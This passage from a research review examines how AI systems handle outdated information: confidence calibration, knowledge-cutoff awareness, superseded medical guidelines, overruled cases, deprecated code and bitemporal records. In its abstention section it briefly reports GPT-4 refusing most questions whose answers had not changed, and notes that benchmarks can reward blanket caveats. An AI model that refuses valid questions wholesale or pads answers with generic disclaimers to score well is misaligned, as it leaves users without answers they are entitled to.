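They tested this on 322 questions with two systems trained on answers from 2018. T5 answered from memory, and DPR searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They scored both systems against the correct answers for 2021, almost half of which had changed since 2018.

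| Adjustment to confidence | ECE, T5 | ECE, DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Confidence set to 0 for every answer that had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The paper reports an improvement of 50% to 60%, but these figures give 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. Applying the same reduction to every answer, with the same average effect, achieved 63% of the gain for T5 and 88% for DPR. The predictions also barely helped the systems tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one stayed at 77% for T5 and rose from 63% to 65% for DPR.

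Replacing DPR's index with a 2021 copy of Wikipedia reduced its ECE only to 0.370, so the adjustment improved calibration more than the newer documents did. But the newer documents also raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.6%, which adjusting confidence cannot do. The predictions can also help a system decide when to search. When DPR with the 2021 index answered the questions whose facts had probably changed, and T5 answered the rest from memory, accuracy reached 20.5% with a search for only 46% of questions.

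### What models say they know

A model that answers from memory should be less confident about events near or after the end of its knowledge. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify where their knowledge ends. Its benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 American facts, each with a date from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures, the month-end share prices of 50 large companies and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The researchers built it for backtests, in which a model "predicts" past events to show how well it might forecast future ones. These tests are useful only if the model hasn't already learned the outcomes.

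Each fact has four prompts. The first asks for the value, usually with four options. The second asks the model to recall the value and lists each option twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission that the model is guessing. The third asks for a prediction, with similar pairs of options. The fourth repeats the third but tells the model to answer as if it were the end of the month before.

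The researchers measured knowledge on 1,340 "controlled" facts. They left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and they scored interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" gave no advantage. Guessing would score about 27%.

| Model | Correct, controlled facts | Claimed to know, all facts | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it said it didn't |
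|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 got 76% of the controlled facts right, and the paper's other figures imply that it claimed to know about 45% of them, a gap of 31 points. The 38% figure for claimed knowledge covers a different set of facts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 76%. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59% right and claimed to know 5%. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51.

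The result shows that an answer of "I don't know" is poor evidence that a model lacks the information, which is what matters for a backtest. It doesn't prove that GPT-5 is badly calibrated. A person who is 60% sure of a share price would also say "I don't know", especially if the only other choice is "I know", and recognising the right figure among four is easier than recalling it.

For outdated answers, the opposite mistake is more dangerous, when a model still claims to know things after its knowledge has ended. The researchers estimated both end dates, and also compared predictions with and without the pretended date:

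| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Claims to know, without and with a past date | Correct, without and with a past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | 39%, 1% | 76%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | 37%, 46% | 44%, 43% |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | 33%, 4% | 43%, 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | 63%, 0% | 41%, 41% |

Llama's claims continued for seven quarters after its knowledge ended. Pęzik and colleagues, who asked about news events, found that this model's knowledge first dropped in February 2023, close to when its claims ended here. Llama may have learned about 2022 in general but not the exact figures. For the other models, the gap was a quarter or less, though a different threshold would increase GPT-4o's from one quarter to six.

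In FinDendro, GPT-5 gave a "don't know" response for practically all of the 231 controlled facts beyond the end of its measured knowledge. The rate was 96% for DeepSeek, 97% for GPT-4o and 78% for Llama. The three stronger models were therefore good at flagging events missing from their knowledge. But FinDendro's facts are dated and never expire, so it doesn't test whether a model would lower its confidence in an answer that was correct when learned but has since changed.

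Instructing the models to pretend it was an earlier date nearly eliminated claims of knowledge in three of the four, but increased them in DeepSeek. Accuracy barely changed in any of them. The denials of knowledge were arguably correct under the prompt, since nobody could have known the outcome on the earlier date. Either way, an instruction about the date can change how certain a model sounds without changing its answer.

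### Confidence after reading documents

Verbal confidence is a percentage that a model writes next to its answer. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered questions from three retrieved Wikipedia passages. The average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method.

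The researchers then added passages to a prompt that already contained the correct one. When two added passages contradicted it, the models got more answers wrong but stated about the same confidence. When the added passages were irrelevant, their stated confidence went up. The models seem to have treated the amount of text as evidence, regardless of its content.

Liu and colleagues trained models to correct this, and calibration improved on both familiar and new question sets. One of their rules is that a model should fall back on its own memory when passages contradict each other. This suits the invented falsehoods in their experiment, but it could make outdated answers more common. If the assistant finds both of the shop's returns pages, they contradict each other, and its memory may contain only the 30-day policy. It would then follow that policy and ignore the new page.

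Confidence can also come from token probabilities, the probabilities a model gives to the words of an answer. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether these reflect when a fact was true. For 2,003 facts about the past, such as Barack Obama's presidency, they compared the probability of the answer when the question contained a correct date ("In 2011, who was the president of the USA?") and when it contained an incorrect one ("In 1998...").

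The five best of the 18 models preferred the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons. However, the most consistent model did so in every comparison for only 6% of facts. This standard is strict because a typical fact had 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones. For outdated answers, how the errors are distributed over time matters more. On average, the probability of an answer fell only gradually outside the period when it was true, so a model may be nearly as confident in the old answer just after a change as it was before. Probability was also relatively high for the year of the change, perhaps because people write a lot about a president's first and last year in office.

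Neither kind of confidence is therefore a reliable sign that a fact is out of date, which fits the earlier evidence of parametric temporal conflicts. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) also found that stated confidence stays high for wrong answers, but its "temporal" comparison concerns confidence before and after solving a problem, not the age of facts.

### Declining to answer

If a system can't state a useful probability, it can at least decline to answer when the risk is high. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should not answer definitively. Its "stale" category contains FreshQA questions whose answers had changed since the latest of the models' cutoffs. More accurate models were worse at abstaining on these questions. Across the whole benchmark, two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the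 models they were based on.

Those models are from 2024 and early 2025, but better reasoning doesn't remove one difficulty of the task. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often register internally that a problem can't be solved, and then answer anyway. But unlike a maths problem with a missing number, which contains a clue that it is unsolvable, the question "How long do I have to return something?" gives no sign that the rule changed last week.

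Retrieved documents can make models even less likely to decline to answer. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without retrieval and 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. This drop is partly desirable, because many of the new answers were correct, but the models also answered when the documents didn't contain enough information.

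To separate these cases, the researchers defined a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this with 93% accuracy on 115 examples labelled by people. The researchers combined this judgement with the answering model's confidence to predict which answers would be wrong, and had the system decline the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Depending on the model and how many questions it declined, this raised accuracy on the remaining questions by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone.

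A sufficient context can contain a wrong answer. This is a deliberate part of the definition, because a system in use has no answer key to compare with. The shop's old returns page is sufficient because it gives a clear and plausible answer. The judging model's prompt includes the date of the question, which might help if a page states its own expiry date, but the old page doesn't.

Google has since built the idea into a product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes an agent that checks whether the retrieved text covers every part of the question and, if not, sends the system back to search for the rest. In its example, the system has found a patient's medication and diet but nothing about allergies. If the system found the shop's old page, no part of the answer would be missing, so it could stop searching.

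### A misquoted figure

The same research is the source of an often-quoted statistic about outdated documents. tianpan.co's *Stale Docs, Confident Answers* (2026) cites Google Research for the claim that "insufficient or outdated context" raises the hallucination rate from 10.2% to 66.1%. The article concludes that confident wrong answers are six times as likely with a stale knowledge base as with no documents.

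The original statement, in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), is about one model, Gemma, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The statement doesn't mention outdated context, and an outdated page that answers the question would count as sufficient. The two figures also seem to cover different questions. The 10.2% appears to be for a whole dataset, while the 66.1% is for the part where the search failed to find enough information, which probably contains harder questions. On the smaller set labelled by people, Gemma's error rate was 34.6% with insufficient context and 25.4% with sufficient context.

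HoH provides better evidence for the article's point because it compared answers to the same questions given with outdated passages and with no documents.

### When the answer key has expired

All these measurements depend on an answer key, which can go out of date too. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and used an automated search to find the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of the benchmarks' answers to these questions no longer matched those the search found. One benchmark still lists China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

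In a manual check, about 10% of the search's answers didn't match the evidence it had found, so the true shares may be somewhat lower. Still, between 17% and 24% of GPT-4o mini's answers to these questions matched the current facts but counted as wrong under the old answer key.

This can turn a measurement of calibration upside down. Suppose a system answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. The key has expired for 25 of them, and the system gave the current answer to 22 of those and the old answer to 3:

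| System | Really correct | Correct according to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly current answers | 90 | 71 |
| Old answers to all 25 changed questions | 68 | 93 |

The good system now looks overconfident by 19 points. A second system that does equally well on the other 75 questions but never updates its answers looks slightly underconfident, even though it gets almost a third of the questions wrong. A developer who trained a model to match this key would teach it to give outdated answers with high confidence.

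The documents in a benchmark can become outdated along with its answer key. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage. Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with current facts 2.7 points more often than with the old key when it answered without the passage, but it agreed with the old key 12.2 points more often than with current facts when it was given the passage.

Some researchers avoid the problem by removing questions whose answers may have changed. *Shared Doubt* (2026), a study of confidence in several languages, used a model to filter out questions such as "who is the ceo of apple" because their answer keys may no longer be reliable. Filtering makes the results more trustworthy but limits them to stable facts. In the example at the start of this section, such a test would measure the 97% but not the 62%. The alternative is to attach a date to every question and score the answer for that date, as HoH does.

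### Useful warnings and blanket disclaimers

A system could avoid overconfidence by warning about everything, and Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4 came close to this in 2023. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed since 2018, but also 79% of those whose answers hadn't. Answers had changed for 49% of all the questions and 53% of the ones GPT-4 declined, so a refusal gave the user almost no information about whether an answer had changed. Its rare answers were more informative, since the correct answer had changed for only about 18% of the questions it answered.

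Tests can reward a system for adding the same caveat to every answer. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues counted a caveat as an abstention and focused on how often models abstained when they should. A system that ended every answer with "this information may be out of date" could get a perfect score on that measure. They also calculated how often abstentions were justified, which would expose such a system, and found that the models they tested rarely abstained without reason.

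Whether a system should answer depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points, answering is worthwhile when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

HoH's scoring sets $k$ at 1, so a system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The 58% from the earlier example is enough. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 80%, and a system that is 58% sure should search again or decline.

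A specific warning can make an answer useful even below that threshold. A customer who reads "The returns page from March 2024 lists 30 days, but I couldn't confirm that this still applies" knows how old the information is and what to check. "This may be out of date" gives neither detail and could equally be attached to an answer about the capital of France. The dated warning is also more reliable than a confidence percentage, because the system can copy the date from the page, but to estimate a percentage it would have to guess how often shops change their returns policies.

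## Replaced medical guidance, overruled cases and deprecated software

Medicine, law and software have formal ways of replacing old information. A medical society issues a new edition of a guideline, a court overrules an earlier decision, and the developers of a software library mark a function as deprecated, which warns programmers to stop using it. A system could look for these signals instead of estimating from a document's age the risk that it is outdated. Other information has no such signals. For example, a shop can change its returns policy without notifying anyone, so an assistant has to guess whether an old page still applies. Even where signals exist, their usefulness depends on whether they identify the expired statement or only the document that contains it.

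### New editions of medical guidance

A new guideline usually appears as a separate article, and the old one stays in the databases unchanged. The new edition may repeat most of the old recommendations, reverse one, and restrict another to fewer patients without highlighting the change.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) measured how often medical conclusions change and whether models keep up. It used Cochrane's systematic reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question. GPT-4o mini turned each review's abstract into a question and one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 had changed verdict. Two annotators checked these 512 changes by hand. For example, a 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections called for better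 studies, while the 2019 update found that the drugs may reduce the risk.

The conclusion stayed the same for two-thirds of the questions. A system that treated every replaced review as wrong would therefore reject a sound conclusion about twice as often as an outdated one.

Eight models then answered the 512 questions without documents, giving the outdated verdict in 32% (OLMo 2) to 41% (DeepSeek V3) of cases. The paper describes this as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge, but random guessing among three verdicts would produce the outdated one 33% of the time. The models were also close to chance when scored against the latest verdicts, so many of them may not have known the answers. In almost half of the cases, the outdated verdict was "not enough information", which is usually less dangerous than recommending a discredited treatment.

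The five models tested with the abstract of the top result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, had F1 scores 3 to 16 points higher than without it, but the best score was only 42 out of 100. F1 accounts for both missed and wrongly chosen verdicts.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, more clearly separated outdated knowledge from guessing. They used language models to find successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic and to extract 721 differences between editions. They turned each difference into a multiple-choice question whose options were the current recommendation, the old one, two invented alternatives and "I don't know".

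| Model | Current | Outdated | Invented (both options) | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation five times as often as the two invented ones combined. If its wrong answers had been random guesses, it would have chosen the outdated one half as often as the other two combined. This is good evidence that its errors tend towards old guidance, although a recommendation that doctors once followed is also more plausible than one a language model made up. Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, instead of dropping at each model's training cutoff.

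Doctors sometimes need the old recommendation, for instance to judge whether a past treatment was appropriate at the time. When the question named the year of the old guideline, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 37.7%. These figures seem to leave out invalid and "I don't know" answers, which would explain why 79.7% is higher than the 70.7% in the table. With ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools that includes literature search, GPT-5 scored 85.3% on current guidance and 51.9% on old guidance. Another system, Biomni, improved accuracy on old guidance but lowered it to 76.6% on current guidance. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but answered wrongly after a general web search added other documents.

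Even finding out which guideline replaced which was difficult. The researchers first looked for earlier editions cited in each guideline, and found at least one for 2,920 guidelines. Checking PubMed's lists of similar articles and cleaning up the results raised this to 3,411. The first search had found no earlier edition for about one in seven of the final set, either because the new edition didn't cite one or because the language model missed it.

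### Decisions whose text never changes

The text of an overruled court decision doesn't show that it has been overruled, because the overruling appears in a later decision. For example, under the two-step test from *Chevron* (1984), a court first asked whether the statute clearly settled the question. If it didn't, the court had to accept any permissible interpretation by the federal agency. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that "*Chevron* is overruled" and required judges to interpret the statute themselves.

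*Loper Bright* did not undo every result reached under *Chevron*. The 1984 decision had also upheld a regulation under the Clean Air Act, and that result still stands, as do the results of other cases that used the *Chevron* test to find an agency's action lawful. Labeling the whole decision "valid" or "expired" would therefore be inaccurate, because a lawyer can still cite it to show that the regulation was lawful but needs *Loper Bright* on whether courts must defer to agencies.

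The old test also remains in other documents. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank, more than 18,000 federal court opinions had cited *Chevron* by the time the Court overruled it. Nobody rewrites those opinions, so a search about agency powers can return any of them.

Lawyers check for such changes with a citator, a database that records how later decisions treat earlier ones. At the large commercial services, legal editors read new decisions and label each treatment, for example as overruling, criticising or distinguishing the earlier case (finding that it doesn't fit the new facts). Thomson Reuters' *Be confident your case is built on good law* explains the flags in its citator, KeyCite:

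| KeyCite signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Red flag | At least one point in the case is no longer good law |
| Striped red flag | A court has overruled part of the case |
| Yellow flag | Later cases treat it negatively, but none has reversed or overruled it |
| Overruling Risk icon | The case relies on one that a court has overruled |

The last signal addresses the problem of the 18,000 opinions, but it can't show whether each one is still good law. An opinion that upheld a regulation under *Chevron* relies on an overruled case, yet its result may stand.

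AI tools can also misapply correct information about whether a case is still valid. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of legal research tools, describes an answer that relied on the abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* after the Supreme Court had overruled that case. The answer cited a later decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and which had a positive symbol from the citator Shepard's. The symbol applied to *Reynolds* as a whole, but the tool had used that decision's description of the overruled test.

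Editors do not always agree on the labels. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) reports a study by Paul Hellyer of 357 citations that at least one of three citators had labelled as negative. All three had labelled only 53 of them that way. A missing flag is also ambiguous. A June 2026 comparison by LexisNexis, which sells Shepard's, covered 1,000 cases. KeyCite left 77.3% of them without a flag, while Shepard's gave 98.7% an indicator. The two found cases that were no longer good law at similar rates, so most of that gap probably concerns cases that are still valid.

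### Can a model do a citator's work?

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of overruled and overruling Supreme Court decisions. The models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, which explicitly overruled the earlier one. In the first task, they had to name every case the decision overruled. In the second, they had to confirm that it had overruled a particular case. In the third, they were asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

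| Model | Named all overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

A model can reject the reversed version by comparing the dates, without understanding either decision. On the confirmation task, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only 3 times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. In a citator, a wrong denial would be worse than an "unknown" because a lawyer would see an overruled case marked as valid. Qwen's scores on the first two tasks are so low that they may reflect a problem with the set-up.

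Overruled cases were harder to identify in older decisions. GPT-5 identified them in 82% of decisions since 1954 but in only 35% of the 17 decisions before 1882.

Giving the model less text may help. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes the first test of a free citator that the non-profit Free Law Project is building. Software found each place where a Supreme Court opinion cited an earlier case and sent the model only the six sentences on either side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than GPT-5, found more than 90% of the overrulings.

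At least one in five of Claude's alarms was also wrong, since only one model, which was not Claude, exceeded 80% precision (the share of alarms that are right). The test set contained roughly 15 overruled cases for every 100 others, and real citations overrule a case far less often. If one citation in 1,000 did, a model with the same error rates would find about 90 of the 100 overrulings in 100,000 citations, but it would also raise more than 3,000 false alarms, all of which an editor would have to check.

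Milder treatment is harder to classify. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models 239 of the citations from Hellyer's study, with the relevant paragraphs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted 79.1% correctly into five broad categories, but always choosing the largest category would have scored about 65%. It identified 21 of the 30 citations that showed a case was no longer valid.

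Statutes are easier to handle when a publisher keeps every version with the dates it was in force. *Asking For An Old Friend* tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. Two systems worked out the date of the facts in each question and searched only the versions in force on that date. Both did substantially better than the models alone on every type of question. Web search gave inconsistent gains and tended to favour newer law even for older facts.

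Without such a collection, someone has to apply each amendment to the old text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which language models did this exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Some laws replace older ones without naming them. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a benchmark of changing legal rules, includes cases where the only sign of the replacement is a new tax bracket or threshold.

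### Functions that are right in one version and wrong in another

Software developers often state exactly what is out of date. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) uses 156 programming tasks that each list the deprecated function, the Android version that deprecated it and the recommended replacement. Medical guidelines rarely have such precise records for individual recommendations.

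Models still write deprecated code, partly because they learned from so much of it. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study that found deprecated usage rates of 25% to 38% in models' code for eight Python libraries. A deprecated function often keeps working until the library's developers remove it, so these rates are not error rates.

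The newest function can also be the wrong one, because many organisations run old versions of a library that lack it. One task in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of version-specific Python code, is to calculate a Bessel function, a standard function in physics. Newer versions of the PyTorch library include it, but with an older version the program has to use SciPy instead. A coding assistant failed this task even though it could search the web. The best models of the time solved only about half of the benchmark's tasks.

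A programmer can check whether code works with a particular version of a library by running it. If the code calls a function that the library no longer contains, the program stops with an error that usually names the function, and a coding agent can read the error and try again. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) uses this check to build a benchmark, running generated solutions with an old and a new version of each library and removing every task whose solution worked with both. The remaining tasks are good tests of whether a model can write for a given version, but their failure rates exaggerate how often ordinary code breaks.

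Medical and legal answers have no equivalent check. A patient may recover despite outdated treatment or get worse despite current treatment, so one outcome is weak evidence about the guideline. A judge may reject an argument that relies on an overruled case, but only after the lawyer has filed it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* reports that outdated documents misled models more often in medicine than in software, and the lack of a check makes this more worrying.

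Running code doesn't always reveal that it is outdated. A deprecated function that still works may produce no error, and a function can keep its name but change its behaviour, so the program runs but returns a different result. Detecting a change in behaviour requires a test with a known answer, run on the same library version the user has.

### What software can read and what needs an expert

| Signal | What software can read | What it leaves open |
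|---|---|---|
| New guideline edition | Organisation, topic and year | Whether the recommendation for this patient changed |
| Amended statute | Dates when each version was in force | Which date governs the dispute, and whether another law replaced the rule implicitly |
| Citator flag | That a later case overruled or criticised this one | Which points survive, and whether cases that relied on it still stand |
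| Deprecation notice | Version and replacement | Whether the replacement behaves the same way |

Software is the best candidate for automatic handling because a system can read the installed version from a project's files, look up the function and run the tests. *ReplaceAPI*, a method described in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), changes code as the model writes it. When the model produces a deprecated call, the method discards the text that follows, inserts the replacement from a lookup table and has the model continue. This adds delay, and it would break code for an older library if the table didn't account for the installed version.

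Statute versions are nearly as suitable if the publisher supplies dates and the facts show which date matters. For guidelines and court decisions, a system can reliably use the signal only as a warning. It can find that a newer edition exists or that a case has a red flag, but a doctor or lawyer still has to decide whether the change affects the answer. The systems tested so far are not accurate enough to replace that judgement, although most of those models are now at least a year old.

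*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a tool for public defenders that searches their office's earlier briefs and internal documents, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases. Its designers considered searching all state and federal case law but decided that this was too unreliable without information about which cases were still valid.

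## Recording when a document applies

A system can use the dates of a statute or guideline only if it stores them with the document. Database researchers who worked on this problem in the 1980s, for records such as staff lists and salaries, concluded that one date per fact isn't enough.

### When a fact held and when the system learned it

Snodgrass and Ahn (1985), in *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, distinguished valid time, when a fact holds in the real world, from transaction time, when the database contains it. In their example, a university promotes Merrie to full professor on 1 December 1982 but doesn't record the promotion until 15 December. The question "What was Merrie's rank on 10 December?" then has two defensible answers. She was a full professor, but the database still listed her as an associate professor.

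A database that keeps only valid time gives the first answer and loses the evidence that it was ever wrong. One that keeps only transaction time gives the second and can't record that the promotion took effect earlier. A database with both needs three rows for Merrie:

| Rank | True from | True until | In the database from | In the database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | 1 Sept 1977 | Open | 25 Aug 1977 | 15 Dec 1982 |
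| Associate | 1 Sept 1977 | 1 Dec 1982 | 15 Dec 1982 | Open |
| Full | 1 Dec 1982 | Open | 15 Dec 1982 | Open |

The first row preserves what the database contained before anyone recorded the promotion.

Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues (1998) settled the field's vocabulary in *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts*, which calls records with both times "bitemporal". The database supplies transaction times, which can't be in the future or change later. Valid times usually come from the user. Transaction times are therefore easy for an AI system to record reliably, but a person or a model has to read each document to find its valid time, and either can make mistakes.

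Recording both times also lets a system distinguish changes in the world from corrections of errors. *TGMS* (2026), a database design for AI agents, has a separate operation for each. When the shop replaced its 30-day limit on 1 July, the system should have ended the valid time of the 30-day record, which is still correct for June. If the limit had always been 28 days and an employee had mistyped it as 30, the system should instead have ended the record's transaction time.

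Some designs blur this difference. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), an update ends only the old version's transaction time, so answering a later question about the past requires inferring when the old fact stopped being true. A fact's valid time typically starts on the date of the conversation in which the user mentioned it. A user who moved to Bristol in May and mentioned it in July would therefore seem to have moved in July.

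*post-graph-rag* (2026), a retrieval system that stores both times, notes that transaction time is mainly useful for reconstructing past answers. Suppose the shop's new page reached the index on 15 July. A search by valid time for 10 July finds the 14-day rule, but a search by transaction time shows that the assistant had only the old page that day.

### From stored dates to an answer

These ideas lead to a procedure with four steps:

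1. When adding a document, record when each rule in it starts and ends, which event decides whether the rule applies (such as the purchase), and which document it replaces.
2. When a question arrives, find the date of that event. This is the question date.
3. Select the rule that applied on that date.
4. If the rule has no known end date, fetch the source again. If that doesn't settle the matter, give the date of the last check in the answer.

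In the notation of *TGMS*, a record has a valid time from $v_s$ up to but not including $v_e$, and a transaction time from $t_s$ up to but not including $t_e$. For a question date $q$, the system selects the records for which

$$v_s \le q < v_e \quad\text{and}\quad t_s \le k < t_e$$

where $k$ is normally the present moment. To reconstruct an old answer, an auditor sets $k$ to the time when the system gave it.

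Suppose the shop's terms are fixed at purchase. On 10 August 2026, a customer writes, "I bought a kettle on 20 May and sent it back on 12 June. Was I in time?" The system has these records:

| Page | Limit | For purchases from | For purchases before | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 30 days | 1 March 2024 | 1 July 2026 | Replaced by new policy |
| New policy | 14 days | 1 July 2026 | No end announced | Replaces old policy |

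The customer returned the kettle after 23 days. The question date is 20 May, so the system selects the old policy and answers that the return was in time. A system that used the newest page would apply the 14-day limit and wrongly answer that the return was nine days late. A filter for rules in force today would cause the same error, because it would discard the old page before it reached the model.

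If the customer doesn't say when they bought the kettle, the system can ask or give both rules: "30 days if you bought it before 1 July, 14 days if you bought it later."

The filter should use the dates when the rule applied, not the date the page was published. A help article from August might explain that "purchases before 1 July keep the 30-day limit". It was published after the purchase but gives the rule that applied in May. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) allows evidence recorded after the question date if it describes what was true on that date, and excludes evidence that became valid only later.

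### Old rules that still govern

Lawyers distinguish a rule that is in force from one that applies to a case. A repealed rule can still apply to events before its repeal. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) measured how much such details matter in deciding whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. Korea changed the size limits in 2015, but a transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The provision is in an addendum to the amending decree, not in the main text.

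Bae wrote the rules as a program and compared its results with listed companies' disclosures in 10,901 annual reports. Adding that one transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. A system with the current definition but not the addendum would have misjudged many of the protected firms.

The newest document may also not apply yet. The US tax authority publishes many of the amounts for a tax year in the autumn before that year begins, so in December 2026 the latest document covers 2027 rather than 2026. In a separate test by Bae, using the previous year's law changed the tax on half of the returns by at least 1%.

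Models also tend to favor new law when they have to decide which version applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code had replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still applied the old statutes to many earlier events. Nine models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the applicable provisions from the correct version of the law. With extended reasoning where available, every model scored above 70% on a sample of new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases.

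The models had the relevant knowledge. They identified which version a provision came from in 88% to 100% of questions, and all scored above 80% on questions about the rules for choosing between versions. A short hint about temporal law raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 24% to 42% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 1% to 11%. More reasoning without a hint rarely helped.

This bias is the opposite of the one in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, where models followed old documents in their prompts. Telling a model to prefer newer sources might reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The system needs to find out which date matters and select the version that applied on that date. A test should check that selection too. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a benchmark for French tax law, checks both the version the system retrieved and the tax rate in its answer.

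### Separating the facts from the choice

Once the search has returned several versions, either the model or ordinary code can choose between them. Reddy and Challaram (2026) argued for code in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, an early version of *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*. Their two-step method, described earlier, lists the matching statements and then picks the one with the highest number. They compared it with having the model read the same search results and answer directly.

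With GPT-4o mini, the two-step method raised accuracy from 67.2% to 78.0%, the average gain of 10.8 points mentioned earlier. The gain was 6 to 8 points with up to 64,000 tokens of stored statements and 21 points with 262,000. But the two methods differed in the model's task, prompt and output format, as well as in who made the final choice. The direct method also used a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0, which makes answers more random.

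A later test kept the extraction step and varied only whether code or the model chose among the extracted candidates. Code did 2.0 points better on average, and no better with 262,000 tokens. Many questions had only one candidate, so there was nothing to choose between. Among the 205 cases with at least two, code led to the right answer in 95.6% and the model in 89.8%. Choosing with code does help, but most of the 10.8 points must have come from something else, probably having the model list the evidence before answering.

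The current version has dropped the original title, which suggested that LLMs cannot track freshness. Reddy and Challaram now write that the main lesson is that it helps to separate finding the evidence from applying a rule to it, "not that LLMs cannot track freshness". There are still good reasons to apply the rule with code, which always makes the same choice from the same candidates and lets developers log that choice and test the rule by itself.

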